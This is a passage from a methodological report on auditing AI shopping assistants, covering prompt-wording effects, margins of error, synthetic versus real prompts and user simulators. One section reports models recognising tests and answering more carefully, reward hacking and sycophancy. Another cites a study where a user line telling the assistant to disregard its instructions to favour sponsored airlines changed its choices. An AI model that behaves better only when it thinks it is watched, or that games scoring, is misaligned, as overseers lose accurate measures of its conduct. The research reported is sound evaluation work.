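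The effect depended heavily on the type of rewording. Adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Types of rewording that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, which matters for comparisons between assistants. Thakur and colleagues relied on language models to confirm that the meaning had stayed the same, and splitting a problem into several questions may have made it unclear what the model was supposed to answer.

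The strongest models show a similar pattern on very easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related prompts for tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture, and gave each prompt to each of 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on four tries at all four prompts in a group.

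Part of that drop occurs because a group offers 16 chances to fail. The distribution of failures is better evidence that wording matters. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. Different models also failed on the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three prompts had 11 failures in total.

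Some of these variants go beyond rewording and change names, the layout of a picture or even the correct answer. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so failures are more common in the test than on easy tasks in general. Still, the results suggest that better models continue to have this problem, and that success on one version of a task is weak evidence of success on a close variant.

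### Wording in shopping audits

Unlike the questions in those tests, recommendations usually have no correct answer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how strongly sales claims influence a model's choice between two almost identical products. One product carried a claim such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", and the researchers raised its price until the model recommended it only half the time. They used the extra price as a measure of the claim's strength. They then repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o with four phrasings of the question.

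| Claim | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak popularity claim | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Moderate popularity claim | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Strong popularity claim | 12.0% | 17.7% | 10.2% | 16.7% |
| Very strong popularity claim | 20.0% | 22.1% | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 17.2% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Neutral sentence | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

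The four popularity claims stay in the same order under every phrasing, but their levels vary by up to about 8 points. With the second phrasing, the strong popularity claim overtakes the statement that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the rankings and rough magnitudes can be trusted, but not the exact percentages. That seems right, although some of the variation must be chance, since each phrasing had only 72 choices at each price.

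Products mattered even more than phrasing in this experiment. For the strong claim, five of the six pairs of headphones gave values between 10.0% and 19.1%, and the sixth was above 26%. An auditor who wanted a better estimate of the average would have needed more products as well as more phrasings.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication of an earlier experiment on sponsored recommendations, reports a far larger change. The assistant's background instructions state that a travel site has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user who wants to fly to Mumbai can choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an ordinary one at $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues tested ten open models and two from OpenAI, then added requests to the user's message, each at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

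| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

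The request for a table nearly eliminated the effect, with no model's rate above 8%. But this isn't strictly a template effect, because a user who asks for the cheapest flight has made a different request. Mixing different kinds of requests in an audit can make the overall rate misleading. If half of an auditor's templates mentioned price and half didn't, the open models' headline rate would be about 24%, which wouldn't be accurate for either group of travellers.

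The request for an independent adviser is closer to a rewording, because it leaves the choice of flight open. It cut the rate from 81% to 4% in Qwen3.5-9B, but the rate in gemma-4-E4B barely changed, going from 45% to 46%.

### The variance of a headline rate

To see how wording affects a headline rate, suppose an auditor asks one assistant about *P* products with *T* templates, *R* times each. If the products and templates are random samples, the variance of the rate is

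Var(rate) = s_product²/*P* + s_template²/*T* + s_interaction²/(*PT*) + s_noise²/(*PTR*).

Each *s* is a standard deviation. The product term measures how much average rates differ between products, and the template term measures how much they differ between templates. The interaction term covers combinations whose rates differ from what the product and template averages would predict, for example if "Is it worth the money?" leads the model to mention the drawbacks of expensive headphones but not those of cheap kettles. Noise is the variation between repeats of the same item. The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics that separates the sources of error in a test score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a fuller version with extra terms for LLM judges and for the settings that control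 randomness.

In the running example, each assistant gives 7,200 responses. If these were independent, the margin of error at a rate of 30% would be 1.1 points. The template term alone gives a margin of nearly 6 points, as calculated earlier for a standard deviation of 10.

The full calculation uses standard deviations of 10 points for products, 10 for templates, 15 for the interaction and 41 for noise. These values are invented, but their squares add up to about the total variance of a yes-or-no score that averages 30%. The table shows the effect of changing the design.

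| Products | Templates | Repeats | Responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 3 | 7,200 | 5.9 points |
| 2,000 | 12 | 3 | 72,000 | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 12 | 30 | 72,000 | 5.9 points |
| 200 | 120 | 3 | 72,000 | 2.3 points |
| 200 | 36 | 1 | 7,200 | 3.7 points |

Using ten times as many products or repeats reduces the margin by at most 0.2 points, because neither number appears in the template term. The last row requires no more responses than the first, but its margin is more than a third smaller because the auditor asks each item once and uses the saved responses for 24 more templates.

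Running the same prompt repeatedly is a popular check on reliability, perhaps because it is easy, but it can mislead because it doesn't measure how much results vary between prompts. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial based on simulated ratings of language learners, agreement between repeated runs was between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet average ratings ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 across four prompts.

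Some repeats are still necessary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect one response per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. An auditor could repeat a small subset of prompts to measure this variation and run the rest once.

The template term may also be small. Messing tried four versions of the prompt around the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. That implies a standard deviation below one point, so with twelve templates the margin of error from wording would be under half a point. In that case, adding questions would use the budget better than adding wordings, as Messing recommends for that test.

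Messing's second example, a safety test, varied the wording of the instructions to the LLM judges but kept the users' questions fixed, so it can't show how an assistant reacts to differently worded questions. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. A further 12.4% came from particular prompts suiting particular judges.

The wording of a template can also affect the scoring. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), a study of brands, points out that a difference between scores for two languages may come from the answers or from how the scoring system handles each language. Similarly, a judge may find omitted drawbacks easier to spot in a long review than in a two-sentence reply. If one template tends to produce short replies, its rate will differ even if the assistant's advice is equally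 good.

### Clustered standard errors

An auditor who has already collected the data can correct the margin by treating all responses from one template as a cluster, a group of observations that may be alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests with several questions about the same text. The ordinary calculation assumes that each response brings new information. The clustered version also adds up how far responses in the same group deviate together:

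SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of responses, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different responses *i* and *j* in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If responses within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and nothing changes. If they tend to be high or low together, the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test called DROP, 1.88 times on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

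Templates can have a much larger effect because their clusters are large. In the running example, each template accounts for 600 of an assistant's 7,200 responses. With a template standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between two responses to the same template is only about 0.048, but this reduces the effective number of responses to 7,200 / (1 + 599 × 0.048), or roughly 244.

Responses about the same product also resemble each other, so the auditor needs to allow for both groupings. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating a separate variance for each source. In the notation of the statistical language R, a simple version is:

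```
score ~ 1 + (1 | product) + (1 | template) + (1 | product:template)
```

With only twelve templates, any estimate of the template variance will be rough. In the tutorial on simulated ratings, the estimate from four prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Twelve templates give a more precise estimate, but if their averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 7 to 17, assuming the averages are normally distributed. The margin from wording in the running example could then be as small as 4 points or as large as 10. Ordinary clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises a correction for small samples.

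### When templates count as a sample

*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised a similar problem in psychology experiments, which tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and uses 20 of each. If the 20 nouns happen to be easy, nearly everyone will be faster on them. Testing more people makes the difference look more certain but doesn't correct for the choice of words. The researcher has treated the words as fixed, as if no other nouns or verbs existed.

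In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests that ignored one source of variation could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time could give them half the time. Clark's remedy was to calculate the test statistic twice, once with people as the sample (*F*₁) and once with words as the sample (*F*₂), and combine them as min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂/(*F*₁ + *F*₂). If *F*₁ is 40 and *F*₂ is 5, the combined value is 4.4, so strong agreement among people can't make up for weak evidence across words. In a templated audit, products correspond to people and templates to words.

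Whether to treat templates as a sample depends on what the auditor wants to claim. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that clustered standard errors assume the population contains clusters missing from the data. If a shopping site only lets customers choose from twelve preset questions, and the audit covers all twelve, there are no other wordings to account for, so the template term drops out and the smaller margin of error is correct. The product term drops out for the same reason if the claim concerns only the 200 products on the list. If customers type their own questions, the templates cover only some of the possible wordings, and leaving out the template term overstates the precision.

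The templates must also be variants of one prompt, and Messing requires the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring to stay the same across them. The running example's twelve templates fail this condition because six ask for recommendations and six ask for comparisons. If every template gave exactly the rate assumed earlier for its kind, 30% or 10%, the standard deviation across all twelve would be 10.4 points, even though wording made no difference within either kind. The auditor should not treat this spread as random error, and should estimate the template variance separately for each kind before weighting the rates.

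Random selection is the hardest condition to meet. When one or two people write all the templates, their wordings probably vary less than shoppers' wordings do. If everyone on the team writes in complete, polite sentences and many shoppers type fragments, the average may also be off, and the standard error would not include that error. The formula is still worth using, but its margin is better read as a minimum. An auditor with access to real requests could sample them at random and turn their wordings into templates.

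### Comparisons between assistants

Template wording matters less in the many audits that compare two assistants on the same items. If a template raises every assistant's rate by 8 points, the difference between them stays the same. The wording changes the comparison only when it affects one assistant more than the other, which is an interaction between template and assistant.

Miller recommends analysing such data as paired differences, subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question before calculating the error. This reduces the error more when the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. Suppose each assistant's rate varies across templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two sets of template averages have a correlation of 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 100 × 0.2), or 6.3 points. With twelve shared templates, the comparison's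 margin of error from wording is 3.6 points. If each assistant had its own twelve templates, it would be 8.0 points.

A correlation of that size is plausible, given the agreement Thakur and colleagues found between models, although their figure is for types of rewording on problems with correct answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. If an audit finds that one assistant omits drawbacks more often than another, a regulator can therefore trust that comparison more than the exact rate for either.

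Comparisons between models can still be badly wrong even when the models receive identical prompts. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of trials and gemma-4-E4B in 45%. When the user asked for an independent travel adviser, the figures were 4% and 46%. An audit would have ranked Qwen as much worse than gemma if it had used only the first wording, and as much better if it had used only the second.

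Cancellation also fails when rates approach 0% or 100%, since a wording can't move every assistant by the same number of points if one of them is already near the limit. When the template requested a comparison table, all twelve models fell between 0% and 8%, which left almost no differences to compare. In the study by Buecheler and colleagues, several sales claims won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, and the differences between them became visible only when the researchers raised the price. An auditor should therefore report the difference between assistants for each template as well as on average. If the sign of the difference changes from one template to the next, the average mostly reflects which templates the auditor chose.

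Shared templates also help when comparing products, but these comparisons use much less data. In the running example, one assistant gives only 36 responses about each product, three for each template. The template effect cancels, but with the interaction and noise assumed earlier, the difference between two products still has a margin of error of about 22 points. An audit that estimates an assistant's overall rate to within 6 points may therefore still fail to detect that the assistant treats one kettle worse than another.

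## How do generated prompts differ from what people ask?

Comparisons with real requests show that model-written prompts tend to be longer and tidier, cover topics more evenly, and include details that people leave out. They are therefore not a random sample of the ways people ask, although the formulas for the margin of error treat an auditor's templates as one.

### Length and vocabulary

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search system of the Danish national encyclopedia, which retrieves articles and uses a language model to answer from them. They took 1,000 queries from the system's logs and had GPT-5.2 write another 1,000 from the articles. An older model then rewrote each generated query once as a keyword phrase and once as a natural question.

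| | Real | Generated | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Three words or fewer | 27.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.2's queries were three times as long as the real ones, even though its instructions included real queries as examples of style. The instructions also required each query to make sense on its own, which probably explains much of the length. Rewriting the queries as keywords corrected the average length but removed most of the variation, whereas real queries include many more very short and very long ones.

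The vocabulary also differed. Real users typically named a topic, such as "Human anatomy", while a generated keyword phrase might be "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". Asking a model whether prompts look human is a poor way to check for this difference. *MirrorBench* (2026), which tests language models that play users, found that high realism scores from an LLM judge did not guarantee a human-like variety of words.

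Hussain and Nielbo's main result concerns a computationally intensive extra step, in which a language model expands the query or drafts a hypothetical answer before the search. They report that synthetic queries implied a need for this step in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it. However, the two figures use different criteria. A real query counted as needing the step if ordinary search returned no documents. Ordinary search returned documents for 62% to 79% of queries in the synthetic sets, so only 21% to 38% needed the step by the same criterion.

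A fairer comparison in the paper covers only queries for which the choice of method clearly affected answer quality. The cheapest method with the top score included the extra step for 63% to 78% of these synthetic queries, depending on the set, and for 52% of the real ones. The synthetic queries overstated the need for this step, but by much less than the gap between 90% and 27.8% suggests.

### Spread over topics

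*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) made a similar comparison for a student-information chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's NotebookLM wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8.

The topics differed as well. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships accounted for 2.2% of the students' questions and 9.7% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered. Generating more questions would not have helped much, because a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, and the rest mostly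 asked about more documents within the same topics.

Kucia and Gawlik then measured how often search systems returned the right page in their top five results. Three systems scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on the generated questions and between 0.53 and 0.55 on the students'. Always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, scored 0.233 on the generated questions and 0.545 on the students', as well as the best search system did on the students' questions.

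Both studies concern document search, where the system matches a query's words against a collection, so query length matters directly. An assistant may answer a five-word question about headphones well, and neither study measured how often assistants mislead shoppers. An auditor therefore can't assume that the gaps would be the same size for assistants, or even that real requests would produce more failures than templates.

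The effect of uneven demand does carry over. Suppose 40% of shoppers' questions concern ten bestsellers. In an audit that gives 200 products equal weight, those ten account for only 5% of the prompts. If an assistant describes well-known products more accurately than obscure ones, the audit's overall error rate will be higher than the rate shoppers encounter.

### Missing context and simulated users

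Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to a single page. Some depended on personal circumstances or live information, and others were too ambiguous. The model wrote the generated questions from the documents, so they all had answers there.

A product template such as "Is {product} worth the money?" names the product in full, while a shopper might write "is it worth it" without mentioning a budget or a purpose. An audit that uses only complete questions can't show whether an assistant asks about the shopper's needs or guesses them.

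People also reveal information gradually over a conversation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) hid the last user message in conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had GPT-5 write the most likely replacement. An LLM judge rated how user-like each message was from 1 to 5. Across 998 pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the replacements 2.94. The gap was about 0.9 points each for brevity and informality, but 1.56 points for information pacing, or how much a user reveals at a time.

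In an audit with several turns, the model that plays the shopper is called a user simulator. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users in 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They gave each simulator the real user's goal and let it talk to an assistant. A language model then described how each user made requests, supplied background and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real users in each cluster, *P*, with the share of simulated users, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

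JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) over the clusters. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
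| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |

The simulators had the real users' goals, so these gaps come from how they behaved, not what they asked about. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reproduced terse, businesslike messages, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users rarely wrote. Mixing two simulators helped only slightly.

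The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the simulators looked close to real users. The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary and subject matter, which is plausible because each simulated conversation had the same goal as a real one.

Simulated users can also change the result of a test. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-service agent on tasks such as returning an order. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. People from four countries then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of the people's. In a sample of failed conversations, the agent was solely at fault in 48.9% of those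 with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves.

The simulations also represented some people worse than others. Across levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with people by an average of 11.7 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Part of each gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used results from five simulated runs, so tasks that had failed every time would probably have looked easier in any later run. Because both groups did the same tasks, this doesn't explain the difference between them.

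Some evidence also favours simulators. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing to check simulators against people. With the best simulator for each task, ratings of assistants correlated at 0.7 with human judgements. That may be good enough for a rough ranking of assistants, even if the simulated users are too polite and the exact success rates are wrong.

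### Recognising a prompt as a test

An unrealistic prompt can also change the answer. If an assistant detects that it is being tested, it may answer more carefully than it would for a customer, and an audit would then understate how often it omits drawbacks.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own conversations came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. When they took real conversations and had GPT-5.2 write a new final response, it labelled 5.12% as tests, so using real prompts removed nearly all the clues.

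Those percentages probably overstate the problem for product templates, because the clues were mostly exam-style questions and requests such as producing a file called solution.py, which shopping questions don't contain. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some safety tests may be recognisable from the task alone, because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work. A question about kettles is ordinary, so it lacks that clue. The repetition in a templated audit would be a strong clue, but the assistant can't detect it if every item starts a new conversation without memory of earlier ones.

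A prompt's wording can still reveal that it is a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated, even when their background instructions described a real deployment. The paper suggests that linguistic patterns in the prompts outweighed the instructions. A model may also detect the difference without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on internal activations distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in each of six open models.

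Attempts to make simulated conversations more realistic have had limited success. In a 2026 experiment with Petri, the auditing agent, researchers gave the auditor model a tool for writing realistic user messages, a language model without chat training that was prompted with many real messages from WildChat. They ran ten audits of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A judge then compared each transcript with real ones and picked the more realistic of each pair.

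With the tool, the opening message won 47% of its comparisons, up from 23%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference. The win rate for whole conversations didn't improve, and the judge cited the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations escalated. These results are more encouraging for a templated audit than for Petri, since an audit of single questions has only an opening message.

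In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real background instructions, tool definitions and code. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the work, did not change significantly. Perhaps recognising a test had little effect on reward hacking, or perhaps the model still recognised too many of the tests for a change to show. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* also points out that collecting such material for each new kind of task takes a lot of work.

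The win rate is an unreliable measure. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that synthetic transcripts won more often when the judge saw them second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. When the same judges scored transcripts one at a time, no synthetic transcript scored higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of zero.

A shopping auditor can test the effect on behaviour directly instead of using this measure. The auditor would collect some real requests, write templated versions with the same meaning, and send both to the assistant. If the assistant omits drawbacks equally often in response to both sets, neither recognition nor wording is distorting the rate much for those requests.

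### How the mix of questions sets the headline rate

Realistic prompts don't remove the weighting problem from the running example, where using real frequencies moved the rate from 20% to 22.3%. The correction can be much larger. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of simple product questions, 8% of comparisons and 35% of questions about faults after purchase. An audit with equal numbers of each reports 15%. If real use splits 70%, 25% and 5%, the rate that shoppers experience is

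0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.05 × 35% = 5.15%.

The assistant's answers are the same in both calculations, but one rate is almost three times the other. In general,

reweighted rate = Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is again the share of real requests of type *k* and *r*ₖ is the failure rate the audit measured for that type. An auditor can get the same result by giving each response a weight of *p*ₖ/*q*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the share of that type in the audit. The weights here are 2.1 for simple questions, 0.75 for comparisons and 0.15 for faults.

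To use the formula, an auditor needs to know the share of each type among real requests, for the same assistant, group of users and period as the claim. A modest sample is enough. If an auditor classified 1,000 randomly chosen requests and found that 5% concerned faults, the margin of error on that share would be about 1.4 percentage points. Each point moved from simple questions to faults adds 0.33 points to the overall rate, so this uncertainty would change the result by less than half a point. The difficulty is getting access to a random sample. A company could publish the shares without releasing any private conversations.

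Reweighting corrects the proportions of the types, but not the items within them. If the audit's questions about faults are clearer than those of real customers, the 35% may be wrong, which would make the weighted rate wrong too. Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasons among the causes, and someone auditing a shopping product would expect different requests in December and July. If the audit has no items of some type, there is no rate to weight, so an auditor can only set limits on what that type might contribute.

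Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If each type has four templates and results vary equally between templates in every type, the twelve templates give only about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones, because 70% of the result now depends on four of them. The auditor could correct this by writing more templates for simple questions, but shouldn't neglect faults, which make up 5% of requests and produce about a third of all failures. The report should give the rate for each type beside the overall figure, because a regulator may care more about a 35% failure rate in a rare but serious situation than about a 5% average.

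### Templates cut from real conversations

Auditors can build templates from people's own wording. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether language models take sides when they help people write about political issues. It started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations. Filtering for English and using GPT-4 to find political subjects and requests for writing help left about 8,700. Four annotators replaced the issue in each message with a slot and removed details that suited only that issue or leaned to one side. They kept the spelling mistakes, so one template reads "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

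Röttger and colleagues combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, to make 2,490,576 prompts. They used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments. If the rate varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error from wording would be 0.3 points with 1,000 randomly chosen templates and 2.9 points with twelve. It would be hard for any team to write 1,000 natural wordings by hand.

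The method doesn't fully reproduce real use. The annotators made 5,362 templates and then removed duplicates, which discarded how often each template occurred. An auditor could keep those counts and use them as weights. Combining every template with every issue also creates requests that hardly anyone would make, such as one for a spy film about cryptocurrency regulation.

The generated prompts also leave out rare subjects, because the researchers found the issues by grouping similar messages and required at least 15 in a group. 39% of the political messages belonged to no group. The researchers also discarded groups of very toxic messages.

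Shopping audits would lose the most from turning messages into templates. "Good headphones for plane under 100" contains a purpose and a budget, and both are lost in a template that must also work for kettles. Separate templates for each product category would keep more of this context. An auditor could also skip templates and send real questions unedited, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did, but then different products would no longer get the same questions.

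### Public chat logs and their users

Two of IssueBench's sources, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, are the main public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected through a website where people could try them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a platform popular with machine-learning developers, by agreeing to the release of their chats. They are probably more technical than the average shopper, and they may have avoided sensitive subjects because they knew their messages would become public.

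Product questions are also scarce in general chat logs. If they made up 2% of conversations, as in the 2025 ChatGPT measurement, a million conversations would contain 20,000. That is enough to collect wordings, but few products on a list of 200 would have enough questions of their own. WildChat would have no questions about products launched since May 2024.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much WildChat's age and skew matter. They had five recent OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 WildChat conversations, measured the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and compared them with the rates in OpenAI's private ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. The two sources' rankings of the models on each behaviour had an average correlation of 0.57. In a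 related study by Williams and colleagues, newer data reduced the error but didn't remove it: the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still separate common behaviours from rare ones when frequencies range from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand. It is much less useful as a headline rate. If an audit based on old chat logs found that an assistant omits drawbacks in 5% of responses, the true rate could be anywhere from under 2% to 15%. Errors were also far larger for behaviours connected with tool use and long tasks, which is a concern for assistants that search shops and compare prices. Chat logs are therefore better for wording prompts than for estimating rates.

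### Mixing real, expert-written and synthetic prompts

Real prompts alone may contain too few examples of rare but serious situations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) combines three sources of prompts to test how AI systems report news. The first is real questions from forums and social media, with very little editing. Experts also write prompts for difficult cases that ordinary users seldom raise, such as hostile framings. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and provide matched pairs, such as the same question asked from opposite political positions. The researchers aim to keep 65% of the prompts unchanged between rounds to track changes over time, and to refresh the rest as the news moves on.

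A shopping audit could use forum posts in the same way, along with expert questions about recalled products and synthetic pairs that differ only in the brand. Forum posts are also skewed, because people often write them after a search has failed and usually explain more to a human reader than they would to a chatbot.

Mixing sources also makes the overall failure rate harder to interpret. If experts write a third of the prompts to expose weaknesses, the overall rate depends on that share. The auditor should report each source separately and estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the real prompts, weighted by usage. The auditor can then use the expert and synthetic prompts to find where an assistant fails without inflating that estimate.

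Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test sets secret so that companies can't tune their models to the prompts. This also prevents outsiders from checking the tests' coverage. An auditor could publish the share of prompts of each type and from each source, along with a sample of retired prompts, and keep only the current prompts private.

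## Do results from templates predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

Real requests are hard to obtain, so auditors would like to use templates instead, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that generated and natural sentences reveal similar biases towards companies and politicians. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, found that results from a short template test of gender bias barely predict which models are biased when they write stories.

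### Swapping names in generated sentences

Elbouanani and colleagues measured whether a model's judgement of a text changes when only the name in it changes. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of twelve tasks, with an X where the name would go. For example, one sentence for rating product quality reads "Customer reviews noted recurring defects and inconsistent performance across several flagship products from X". The sentence contains the evidence for a low rating, so the right label is the same whichever company X is. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 a few randomly drawn keywords each time to keep the sentences varied.

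They filled the slot with the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries or 1,200 companies. Sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then classified the resulting texts in three languages, using four versions of the instructions. This produced 1.9 billion data points, about half of them on companies.

Each label has a weight, such as 3 for positive, 2 for neutral and 1 for negative. For a name *e* in sentence *j*, the raw score is the expected weight, given the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels:

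s(*e*, *j*) = Σ *w*ₖ P(label *k* | *e*, *j*).

The next step standardises this score within the sentence. It subtracts the average over all names, μⱼ, and divides by their standard deviation, σⱼ:

δ(*e*, *j*) = (s(*e*, *j*) − μⱼ) / σⱼ.

The bias score for a name is the average δ over all sentences in the task. A positive score means the model judges the same texts more favourably when they contain that name.

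Here is an invented example with three companies and two sentences. The first sentence is lukewarm, and the second is plainly negative.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1: positive / neutral / negative | 20 / 70 / 10% | 10 / 70 / 20% | 10 / 80 / 10% |
| Expected weight | 2.10 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Standardised | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Sentence 2: positive / neutral / negative | 0 / 2 / 98% | 0 / 1 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
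| Expected weight | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Standardised | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Bias score | +1.22 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

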